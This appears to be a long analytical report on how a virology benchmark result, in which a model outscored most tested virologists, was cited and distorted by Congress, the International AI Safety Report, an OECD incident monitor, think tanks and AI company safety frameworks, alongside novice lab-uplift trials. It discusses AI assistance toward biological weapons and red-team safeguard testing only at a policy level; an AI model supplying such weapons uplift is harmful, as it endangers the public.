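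Ossoff cited studies of specialized software, including one in which researchers retrained a drug-discovery model to produce toxic molecules. These studies suit a letter about DNA orders better than the VCT does, since they concern what somebody might design and then try to have made. His summary is loose. He wrote that AI can now develop synthetic DNA and RNA, but AI can propose a sequence, which a company or a machine still has to manufacture. None of his four questions depended on chatbots' results on a virology test. The first was about the government's overdue screening rules, and the others were about limiting harm from new technology, regulating AI in biology and tightening the rules on synthetic DNA.

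Other summaries reported the demand but omitted the comparison with virologists. The newsletter of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises Congress, reported that 69 AI and national security leaders wanted mandatory screening. The reasons it mentioned were the convergence of AI with biotechnology and the growth in requests for synthetic DNA.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a two-page brief for members of Congress and their staff dated July 16, also described the letter without the comparison. It quoted Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, as saying in June, "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." Her remark is compatible with chatbots doing well on the VCT, because explaining why somebody's cells died doesn't require a brand-new idea.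 But a member who relied on the brief would have learned about Doudna's doubts and not about the test.

The brief is mainly about AI that designs DNA sequences, including ones that current screening might miss. Its analysts pointed out that such designs may not work when someone makes them. That caution is sensible for design software, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that helps with established lab methods, where the question is whether a person can carry out the advice.

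### Bills, and whether any law rests on the result

The research service listed several biosecurity and biotechnology bills then before Congress. The closest to what the letter requested is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which covers the security of DNA synthesis. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has argued for it by saying that scientists need genetic material to study disease but others could use it to make weapons. His argument, as Legis1 (2026) reported it, is about access to materials and would have applied equally before ChatGPT existed.

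Another bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, comes closer to the VCT's subject. It would establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and require a study of safeguards against people using AI to develop biological and other weapons. A sponsor could reasonably cite the VCT as an example of an evaluation tool. But the research service described the bill without mentioning virologists, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that the test influenced the drafting.

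A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity on September 16. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* lists three witnesses: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. The witness list doesn't show whether the VCT came up. Members of the House's biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority but said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year.

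The timing of the presidential order that Fulcher asked about is weak evidence that the VCT influenced it. President Trump signed the order on May 5, 2025, less than two weeks after the VCT's release. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace rules on DNA screening. But those rules dated from 2024, and the passage that the research service quoted calls for a "commonsense approach" to screening and does not mention chatbots. More than 400 days after the order, Ossoff was still asking whether the new rules existed.

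No federal law or provision can be shown to be based on the VCT result. According to the research service, as of July 2026 Congress had not enacted any law giving agencies broad powers over AI, in biology or in general. The strongest documented use of the result in the legislative debate is the June letter, whose signatories cited it as one example supporting a policy they would have wanted anyway.

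## Government-backed reports and company safety documents

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the science on AI risks, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organizations have nominated advisers. Its writers work independently, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The second edition, published on February 3 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), includes the VCT result twice in its section on biological and chemical risks.

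### One figure, two settings

The figure first appears in the list of key information at the top of the section, which a busy official is most likely to read. Bengio and colleagues wrote that in one study a recent model had "outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols". Their next sentence begins "However, substantial uncertainty remains", and explains that the effect on risk is unclear because anyone making a weapon still needs materials and because uplift studies are difficult to conduct. Few other restatements of the figure caution so soon afterward against drawing conclusions about weapons.

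That caveat is about what the capability means for risk and doesn't qualify the capability itself, so a reader could still picture a virologist and a model troubleshooting a failed experiment in the lab. The sentence before the figure mentions "benchmarks measuring knowledge", which hints at a test. But Bengio and colleagues didn't tell readers that the experts answered written questions, or that each worked alone on questions from their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on SecureBio's benchmark for AI agents, conveyed the first of these details in a few words by describing the earlier result as being about "difficult virology troubleshooting Q&A". It added that the result did not address whether such knowledge carries over to multi-step work.

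Two pages later, Bengio and colleagues repeated the 94 percent figure, this time naming o3, as evidence that models can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'", which they defined as practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on lab experience. "Some kinds" is accurate, because a written test doesn't measure manual skill. But they didn't repeat the caveat from the key information. In the next sentence, they reported that some experts think AI makes developing a biological or chemical weapon somewhat easier than internet access alone does. A reader who starts at this paragraph therefore sees the claim about weapons directly after the test score, without the caveat, although the next heading describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed".

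Bengio and colleagues also cited the study, along with two sources linked to AI companies, as suggesting more broadly that AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". The VCT has some bearing on this, since the virologists could search the web and still scored well below o3. But nobody in the study received assistance from a model, and the designers had left out the most hazardous material. Bengio and colleagues did warn in the same sentence that larger studies are needed.

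A chart in the same section shows models' scores on several weapons-relevant benchmarks as percentages of the experts' scores, so 100 percent means a model has matched them. On that scale, o3's 43.8 percent on the VCT would become about 198 percent of the expert average. o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, but the higher figure can make it sound as if it has mastered the subject. Another problem with the comparison is that the experts answered different sets of questions.

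Hendrycks, Götting and Donoughe, who worked on the VCT, are listed as informal reviewers, so they had some opportunity to comment. The list doesn't show which sections they read or what they suggested, so it can't establish that they approved the wording, but the report's writers did have a way to reach them.

### The wording of October 2025

An earlier version of the sentence appeared four months before, in an update to the first edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that "current language models" could troubleshoot virology protocols better than "94% of tested subject experts". The word "tested" limits the claim to the virologists who took part. The February version omitted it, but corrected the mistake of attributing the result to "current language models", since the 94 percent applied only to o3.

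In the update, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence "limited and contested", noted that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and warned that evaluations might not capture the conditions in which somebody would develop a weapon. They were inconsistent about timing. They open the section on biological risk by saying that AI systems "could soon" help users to develop biological weapons, but in the key information a page earlier they describe AI as already "uplifting" biological threats.

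On the day the update was released, its chair and two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, published an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that models can now troubleshoot virology protocols "at expert levels", which is more modest than the percentile and probably better for general readers. In the next sentence, which begins "In other words", they concluded that models with advanced scientific capabilities "could now assist in developing biological weapons".

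The article uses "in other words", which normally introduces a paraphrase, to introduce an inference. It also has "now" where the update, released the same day by some of the same people, has "soon". The article does caution that real problems are more complex than standardized test questions, but that caution appears several paragraphs earlier, in a passage on the effects of AI in society and at work.

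### What two summaries kept

The 2026 report is more than 200 pages long, so many people will have read about its findings in someone else's summary. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) appeared on Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, on the same day as the report. The post, by a writer affiliated with the University of Virginia, reports the 94 percent figure accurately and keeps the reference to benchmarks that measure knowledge. It then interprets the result as a "qualitative leap" toward providing "the kind of tacit, hands-on knowledge" that used to require years in a laboratory.

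The post makes a small but important change to the report's wording. In the report, "hands-on" describes the experience people learn from, whereas in the post it describes what the model provides. A cook learns from hands-on experience both to notice that a sauce is about to split and to whisk it back together. A chatbot might explain the warning signs from a photograph, but it can't give anyone the physical skill of whisking. The post also drops the qualifier "some kinds of", which was the only other sign that models might supply just part of this expertise.

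The writer admitted to being "still a skeptic" about AI systems that work as scientific collaborators, and the post ends with a call for wet lab studies of how much AI really helps people. That is sound advice, but a reader who had accepted the earlier sentence about hands-on knowledge might not see why such studies were still needed.

The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, which publishes briefs on political and security risks, released the second summary a day later. The brief, Fattahi (2026), has the same main title as the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It gave the o3 figure but left out the sentence on uncertainty. Fattahi instead wrote that natural language interfaces "make these capabilities accessible to users without specialist expertise".

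The report's point about interfaces concerns specialized tools for designing molecules, which developers have begun to connect to chatbots so that people can operate them in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues wrote that little research exists on how much this widens access, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear. Fattahi applied the point to virology troubleshooting, which o3 already did through a chat window, and left out the uncertainty. The passage combines two accurate points, but together they suggest that untrained users can now draw on abilities beyond those of 94 percent of experts.

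Fattahi reported uncertainty on other subjects, including AI's effects on jobs and on the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, and the brief uses a formal probability scale for its political forecasts. The brief keeps some of the original caution by mentioning that companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, but this appears in a different section from the 94 percent figure.

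| Check | October 2025 update | 2026 report | Rogue Scholar post | Fattahi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | No: models "troubleshoot" protocols | Partly: mentions benchmarks of knowledge | Partly: keeps that mention | No |
| Comparison made | Partly: "tested" experts, but credits models in general | Partly: names o3, without matched specialties | Partly: as in the report | Partly: as in the report |
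| Answers, not lab work | Partly: a general warning about evaluations | Partly: treats uplift studies separately | No: "hands-on knowledge" | No |
| Limits on weapons inferences | Yes | Yes, though not beside the repeated figure | Partly: asks for wet lab studies | Barely: companies could not rule out help to novices |

By October 2025, before either summary was written, the written format and the matched specialties were no longer mentioned, so a summarizer would have had to open the original study to restore them. The caveat limiting inferences about weapons was still there in February, one sentence after the number, but Fattahi left it out. The report had never explicitly distinguished answering questions from doing laboratory work, which made it easy for the Rogue Scholar post to omit the distinction altogether.

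### How a news story became an OECD entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents drawn from news coverage. A machine wrote most of the monitor's entry on the VCT, "AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns", though the entry looks like an international body's finding. The label "[AI generated]" follows the summary of the study and the explanation of why the monitor included it, but not the title. In a notice on the page, the OECD asks readers not to report the information as its official views or those of its member countries.

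The explanation begins with "The article explicitly involves AI systems", so the software was assessing a news story, not the study. The story was probably Chow's in *Time*, or one based on it, because the summary lists the same four research institutions in the same order and uses the same examples, ChatGPT and Claude. Chow wrote that the study "claims" models outperform virologists, but the machine-written summary uses "shows".

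The software improved on Chow's story in one respect by changing "problem-solving in wet labs" to "advanced lab troubleshooting tests", which lets readers know there was a test. The summary doesn't mention the experts' specialties or the share of them that the models outscored, though Chow's story didn't give that share either.

The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD entry classes the VCT story as a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet" but non-experts might misuse the models to create bioweapons. The VCT arguably meets that low standard. But the entry also lists death and injury as the types of harm, and the general public as those affected. Anyone who counted entries by type of harm could therefore include these test results among events linked to deaths.

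Someone who cites the OECD for the claim that AI outperforms virologists is therefore citing a machine-generated paraphrase of a journalist's account. The entry adds no evidence to the study, so *Time* and the monitor are not two independent confirmations of the claim.

### Official tests that resemble the VCT

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models, so its results are separate from the VCT's, though a reader could easily confuse the two. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says current systems are "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments. This figure compares a model's score with the experts' average, while the VCT's 94 percent is the share of experts a model outscored. If experts average 30 points and a model gets 57, the model is 90 percent better, whether it beats all of the experts or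 only most of them.

Another of the institute's percentages can be misread. On open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, models exceed its expert baseline "by up to 60%". The biology baseline was 38 percent, so a relative increase of 60 percent would bring a model's score to about 61 percent. A reader who took the figure to mean percentage points would think the score was 98 percent.

AISI's experts also differ from the VCT's. They were PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know very little about why a cell culture has died. But AISI was unusually direct about the limits of question-and-answer tests, writing that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the lab support that PhD researchers give. It therefore also tests whether models can write usable protocols, and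 some of those protocols have since proved feasible in a real lab.

The accompanying UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, covers biology and chemistry in one sentence. It describes systems outperforming PhD-level researchers "on scientific knowledge tests" and "helping non-experts succeed at ..." that was previously out of reach. The first claim states the test format more clearly than most reports on the VCT do. The second needs separate evidence from people working in labs, but because the two are joined by "and", readers could easily assume that the test scores provide it.

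In the United States, Los Alamos National Laboratory has tried to collect evidence of that second kind. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), its researchers gave staff with no lab experience a practical task, with either an AI model or only the internet to help them.

### Two American policy institutes

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science and security, held a meeting on AI and biology in June 2025 and published its findings the following January. One of the background papers staff wrote for participants mentions the VCT. In the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Yong-Bee Lim wrote that language models show "aspects of expertise" matching or exceeding those of PhD-level scientists on benchmarks such as the VCT. The word "aspects" is careful, but "PhD-level scientists" is vaguer than necessary,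 since the experts were virologists answering questions from their own fields.

Lim's footnote cites the AI Frontiers commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott instead of the study. Lim didn't repeat their claim that models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, but readers who follow the citation will find it there.

Another background paper in the same volume, by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, gives a different impression of the same model. Chaudhry noted that OpenAI had rated o3 a "medium" risk for biological and similar weapons, and described AI assistance in this area as "currently marginal" but changing. He didn't mention the VCT. Both papers could be right, because a model can do very well on troubleshooting questions and still add only a little to an attacker's chances, but neither author pointed this out.

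In its main findings, the federation advised policymakers to avoid "overconfidence in either direction", whether by assuming that impressive outputs translate into real capability or by assuming that today's obstacles will last. This is an excellent one-sentence guide to interpreting the VCT, but the report gives it on page 4 and covers the test on page 18.

The most accurate short restatement from a policy institute came from Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) said that a leading American model had "outperformed every human expert tested on a benchmark of practical virology knowledge". The sentence gives the type of test, restricts the claim to experts who took it, and uses the newer GPT-5.5 result instead of the year-old figure for o3. A footnote names the model and leads to SecureBio's assessment. However,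 the sentence doesn't mention the experts' specialties. It also presents the score as an example of how quickly AI, biotechnology and engineering are converging, although a virology test can illustrate only the progress in AI.

Further on, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues distinguished computer tasks from wet-lab work. They concluded that AI can substantially lower information barriers, but that tacit knowledge and hands-on skill "remain significant barriers" in the lab. Three pages later, they wrote that language models help less capable actors by lowering "information and tacit knowledge barriers", including by troubleshooting failed experiments. The two statements are compatible if they concern different kinds of tacit knowledge, but both use the same term, so a reader could quote either one against the other.

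Like the OECD's monitor, the Belfer team used AI, including GPT-5.5, the model whose score it reported. The team said that the models helped with preliminary investigation and organization, and that people wrote every word and checked the facts.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also summarized the White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, three months after the VCT. The plan warned that AI systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", including in the development of biological weapons, and recommended that the government evaluate leading models. In their summary, neither point is based on a comparison with virologists.

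### What companies promised and what they measured

The VCT's researchers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and Chow asked the companies what they had done. Early in his story, he described xAI's framework as "pledging its intention" to add virology safeguards. He quoted the framework's weaker phrase, "potentially utilize", only near the end, so a reader who stopped halfway would have wrongly thought that xAI had promised to add them.

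In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) still used noncommittal language, outlining thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" to improve safety. This wording makes it hard for outsiders to hold xAI to a threshold, even a precise one.

By the end of the year, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorted the company's evidence more usefully, into dual-use capabilities, abuse potential (such as how easily a user can get around a model's refusals) and worrying tendencies (such as deceiving the user). A VCT score would belong under dual-use capabilities. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one refused dangerous requests and the other didn't.

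Before releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran a thousand-hour red-teaming campaign, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. The company told Chow that it had flagged and blocked 98.7 percent of unsafe conversations about biology. That figure doesn't show how many VCT questions o3 would refuse, because a filter could stop nearly every request that OpenAI considers unsafe and still let a user ask why half the cells in a dish have come loose.

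Anthropic included VCT results in its system cards, which describe how it tested its models, but according to Chow it didn't propose specific new safeguards in response. On *Frontier Red Team*, a web page about its safety testing, the company wrote that within a year Claude had gone from underperforming "world-class experts" on the test to comfortably exceeding them. SecureBio described the baseline group only as expert virologists, so "world-class" makes Claude's achievement sound greater. Anthropic also described the scenarios as "in a lab setting", which has the same ambiguity as *Time*'s "in wet labs". But just before this, it cautioned that Claude could not do science autonomously at an expert level, so a careful reader would not conclude that the model had run an experiment itself.

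When OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards in 2025, both said they lacked definitive proof that their new models crossed a dangerous threshold but couldn't rule it out, according to Bengio and colleagues. They gave this as their reason, rather than a score against virologists. In June 2026, Anthropic went further and concluded that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. This is a judgment about weapons, and a far stronger claim than a VCT score can support. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which pairs of generalist biologists used the models to design protocols. Graders rated the protocols as comparable to or better than the work of specialist teams, though nobody carried them out.

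In November 2026, Reflection AI gave the fullest company account of what the VCT can and can't measure. Its report on Beam said that the test covers virology knowledge relevant to risk "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The company added that the VCT does not directly assess whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether anyone can carry out the work, or whether the model's help improves a user's experiments. Reflection AI used only the text-only questions, and it warned against applying its results to the full test with images.

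Reflection AI marked any response that didn't match the answer key as wrong and did not count refusals separately. A model that refused a tenth of the questions would lose those marks even if it could have answered them correctly, so a low score could reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge.

| Check | OECD entry | Federation of American Scientists | Belfer Center | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
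| Question format | Mostly: "troubleshooting tests" | Partly: a benchmark, with no description | Mostly: a benchmark of practical knowledge | Yes: includes the strict marking |
| Comparison made | Partly: PhD-level virologists, without specialties | Barely: "PhD-level scientists" | Mostly: every expert tested, without specialties | Partly: an expert score, without specialties or working conditions |
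| Answers, not lab work | Partly: only through the word "tests" | Partly: discusses lab skill, but far from the test | Yes: separates computer tasks from wet lab work | Yes |
| Limits on weapons inferences | Barely: no harm "yet" | Yes, in the main findings | Yes | Yes |

Reflection AI had a commercial reason to be so thorough about the limits, because it had to decide whether Beam was safe to release. Beam is an open-weight model, so the company can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". Yet Beam scored 61 percent on the benchmark closest to that risk, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers lab methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. That was the highest score of the 13 open models compared, and well above the reference score of 31 percent, which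 exceeds the median for human experts. That test also consists of written questions, so the "Limited" rating may be correct. But the limits that Reflection AI listed show only that high scores can't prove a model is dangerous, not that the model is safe.

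## Trials that compare answering questions with laboratory work

The most common error in coverage of the VCT is to treat answering questions about laboratory work as doing the work. eWeek, for example, wrote in a headline that AI surpassed virologists in "lab tasks". The error comes from a reasonable guess that someone with an expert adviser on hand will soon manage the work. In February 2026, two research teams published studies that tested versions of this guess. In one study, language models helped novices a great deal in answering benchmark questions. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, and those with models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those without.

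### Novices and a written test

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English, film and communications. Over two months, these ten answered questions from six benchmarks, including the VCT, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the internet. Because the same people worked both ways, the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being equally able. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer design and coding tasks, each with or without models.

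On the VCT, the novices got 27.7 percent of the questions right with models and 5.1 percent without, so with models they passed the experts' average of 22.1 percent. But the comparison with the experts was uneven. Zhang and colleagues allowed novices up to an hour and a half for each question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts had also answered questions from their own specialties, while the novices answered a set of 60 that the researchers gave them. The percentages also come from small numbers of answers. If each condition produced about 60 answers, the novices got about 17 right with models and three without.

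The 5.1 percent is also low partly because SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer with web search, so novices with only the internet were bound to do badly. The comparison fairly measures how much models help with the kind of question that remained. It probably exaggerates how much they would help with ordinary lab problems, many of which a beginner can solve by watching a video.

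Zhang and colleagues wrote that, across all eight benchmarks in the study, novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the number is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. Odds rise faster than accuracy, in this case from 1:19 to about 1:5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also reports that the novices were 4.16 times more accurate.

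Models working alone usually did better than novices working with them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent, experts 32.5 percent and novices with models 25.3 percent. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that AI beat the experts on that test, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that a novice with AI could do the same. Some of a model's ability is therefore lost when a novice uses it, even when the whole task is on a screen.

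The advantage disappeared on the long-form virology test, a design exercise in several parts that took up to 13 hours. Fifteen of the technically trained participants attempted it. Those with models averaged 53.4 percent and those without averaged 58.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by giving every participant the key scientific paper, which participants then had to read closely but didn't have to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is too flawed to show that models are useless for long tasks, but it suggests that much of their value lies in finding information, and that they help less when people already have the right source.

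Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, promoted it by saying that years of biology study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours with an LLM". But the study showed only that novices could approximate a test score. Zhang and colleagues were more careful on this point, writing that how the findings carry over to a physical laboratory "remains an urgent open question".

### Novices in a laboratory

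A second team had studied that question over the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports their trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had been much shorter. This trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

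Participants came to the lab for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, gave them no technical training except in safety, and made them pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. The models had no safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so refusals by these filters can't explain a weak result. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

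The trial had five tasks. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core workflow, and before the trial began, they chose completion of all three as the main measure of success. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The percentages for tasks other than cell culture and the core workflow are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues reported.

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
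|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells and keeping them healthy | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| Core workflow (the middle three) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The result in the bottom row, four people against five, is the one that made news. Even those nine had not built a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate, partly for safety, and supplied the equipment and materials. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the core tasks as those "necessary to synthesize a virus from scratch", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that about one novice in 17 had synthesized a virus.

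Models seem to have helped most with cell culture. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, and passed the threshold. That comparison deserves less weight because it leaves out the people who gave up, and because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a significant result by luck. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and so reaches significance more easily.

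Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI models, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is a reasonable summary of weak evidence but can't replace the main result.

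The researchers then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the work differently.) The steps within a task depend on one another, since anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the first four. A few extra people who got started would therefore put their group ahead at every later step. A second statistical model gives a fairer figure. It estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

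### Where the novices got stuck

The natural explanation for the weak result is that chatbots supply knowledge, but the novices lacked manual skill. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and someone learning to handle cells without contaminating them would understandably prefer to watch it done. Over the eight weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

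Models helped least with assembling DNA. Before starting the manual work, the novices had to work out which pieces and materials would fit together, and the models frequently gave them wrong answers. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the policy research organization RAND, later went through the notebooks and chat records to see how much this mattered. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had asked for the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though the others had failed at the laboratory work. The notebooks showed that many had asked for a long list that happened to include the right items, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people had chosen a combination that could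 not work, and four more had chosen an unsuitable method. That left 29 with any chance of success, of whom 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

The 41 percent may be too high, since people who plan well may also work carefully, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. These counts cover only the group with models, so they don't show whether novices with the internet alone chose badly as often. Still, more people in the group with models failed at planning (31 chose wrongly) than at laboratory work (17 failed after choosing correctly).

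This is a problem for anyone who treats benchmark scores as a guide to how well a model gives advice. When Justen compared models with experts in 2025, the best models had already passed the expert baseline on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about this kind of DNA work. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models partly for their scores on such tests. The models still misled the novices, so part of the gap comes from the difference between answering a well-made question well and doing the same with whatever a beginner types.

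### How both studies can be right

The novices in both studies had much the same models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models can't account for the difference between the studies. Active Site's participants also knew at least as much biology. Half of them were studying it or a related science, while the people who beat the experts' average on the VCT had studied subjects like film and English.

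A novice can pass a VCT question to a model almost unchanged, but in the lab the novice has to write the question and supply any photograph. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, according to records that covered OpenAI's and Google's models but not Anthropic's. However, neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in growing cells.

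Novices also have to decide when to believe a model's answer. On the written benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, which makes sense if the model usually knows more than the person asking. Deferring to a wrong answer does more harm in a lab, where ordering the wrong materials can waste a week rather than lose one mark. Novices were also poor at judging when to trust an answer. When participants using models on the benchmarks said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time.

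Longer procedures are also harder to complete. If a hypothetical procedure has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 80 percent of the time, the novice completes the whole procedure about 11 percent of the time. Advice that raises the success rate on each step to 85 percent raises the completion rate to about 20 percent, so most attempts still fail. If the advice helps with nine steps but is wrong about the tenth, nobody who follows it finishes. Something like this may have happened in the trial, where people with models got further through most tasks but finished assembling DNA no more often than the others.

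Manual skill is still part of the explanation, though perhaps a smaller part than people expected. Jia and colleagues divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. The trial partly supports this estimate, because more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep cells healthy, well above what the researchers had expected. It also gives a reason for caution, because very few people in either group could combine the skills.

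If Jia and colleagues are right, the VCT is at the difficult end of their scale and most of a beginner's problems are at the easy end. A model may be very good at explaining a strange failure in a competent person's experiment but of little use to someone who ordered the wrong materials. The September review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, since they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. About half of the participants in Active Site's trial came from biology-related fields, but Hong and colleagues found no sign in the cell culture task that people with more biology experience gained more from models. This was a weak check, since nobody in the trial had much experience at the bench.

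### Why the trial does not show that models are no help

Active Site's trial found no clear difference between the groups on its main question, but it was too small to show whether the model had an effect. Nobody could have known this beforehand. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to complete the core workflow. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted 12 and 27 percent, which were still far too high.

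So few people finished that two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the result, giving that group six to the other group's five, or 7.8 percent against 6.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had truly doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time.

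The trial makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 models have a huge effect on people like these participants, but a modest, useful effect is still entirely possible. If models had given most novices the abilities of a trained virologist, as some of the 2025 coverage implied, dozens of people in the group with access to models would have finished, and the difference would have been obvious even with half as many participants.

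Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk varied much less after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. Some of that agreement may be justified, but one trial in which nine people succeeded is a weak basis for it.

The other limit is the age of the models. Participants began with models from the first half of 2025. They got access to GPT-5 only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to an updated Claude model four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as a worst case for newer models, or for chatbots connected to other tools and laboratory equipment.

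### Whether the gap has narrowed since

No later randomized trial of novices in a working laboratory is known, including any with 2026 models. The September review still relied on the two February studies for its account of novices. The newer evidence is about the models themselves, and it is mixed.

In the second half of their work, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly written requests better. Wrong advice held back many people in the trial, so a repeat with current models might well find a larger benefit. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested only the advice, and nobody tried the improved answers in a laboratory. The exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026 also involved no laboratory work. Pairs of biologists designed protocols that graders rated highly, but no one carried them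 out.

Other developers have begun to build tests that more closely resemble daily lab work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. (The test comes from their company, Gamow Labs, and is different from the older LAB-Bench.) The agents then chose the next step, and the researchers graded each choice against the lab's actual decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one.

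A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This also helps explain the VCT results, because the experts who chose the facts for each question in effect gave the models a hint. Reilly and colleagues deliberately withheld that help, and models that outscore virologists on written questions would probably lose some of their lead if the VCT questions left it out too. The comparison is loose, since the LabBench tasks are not about virology and each agent tried each of the 20 tasks only once.

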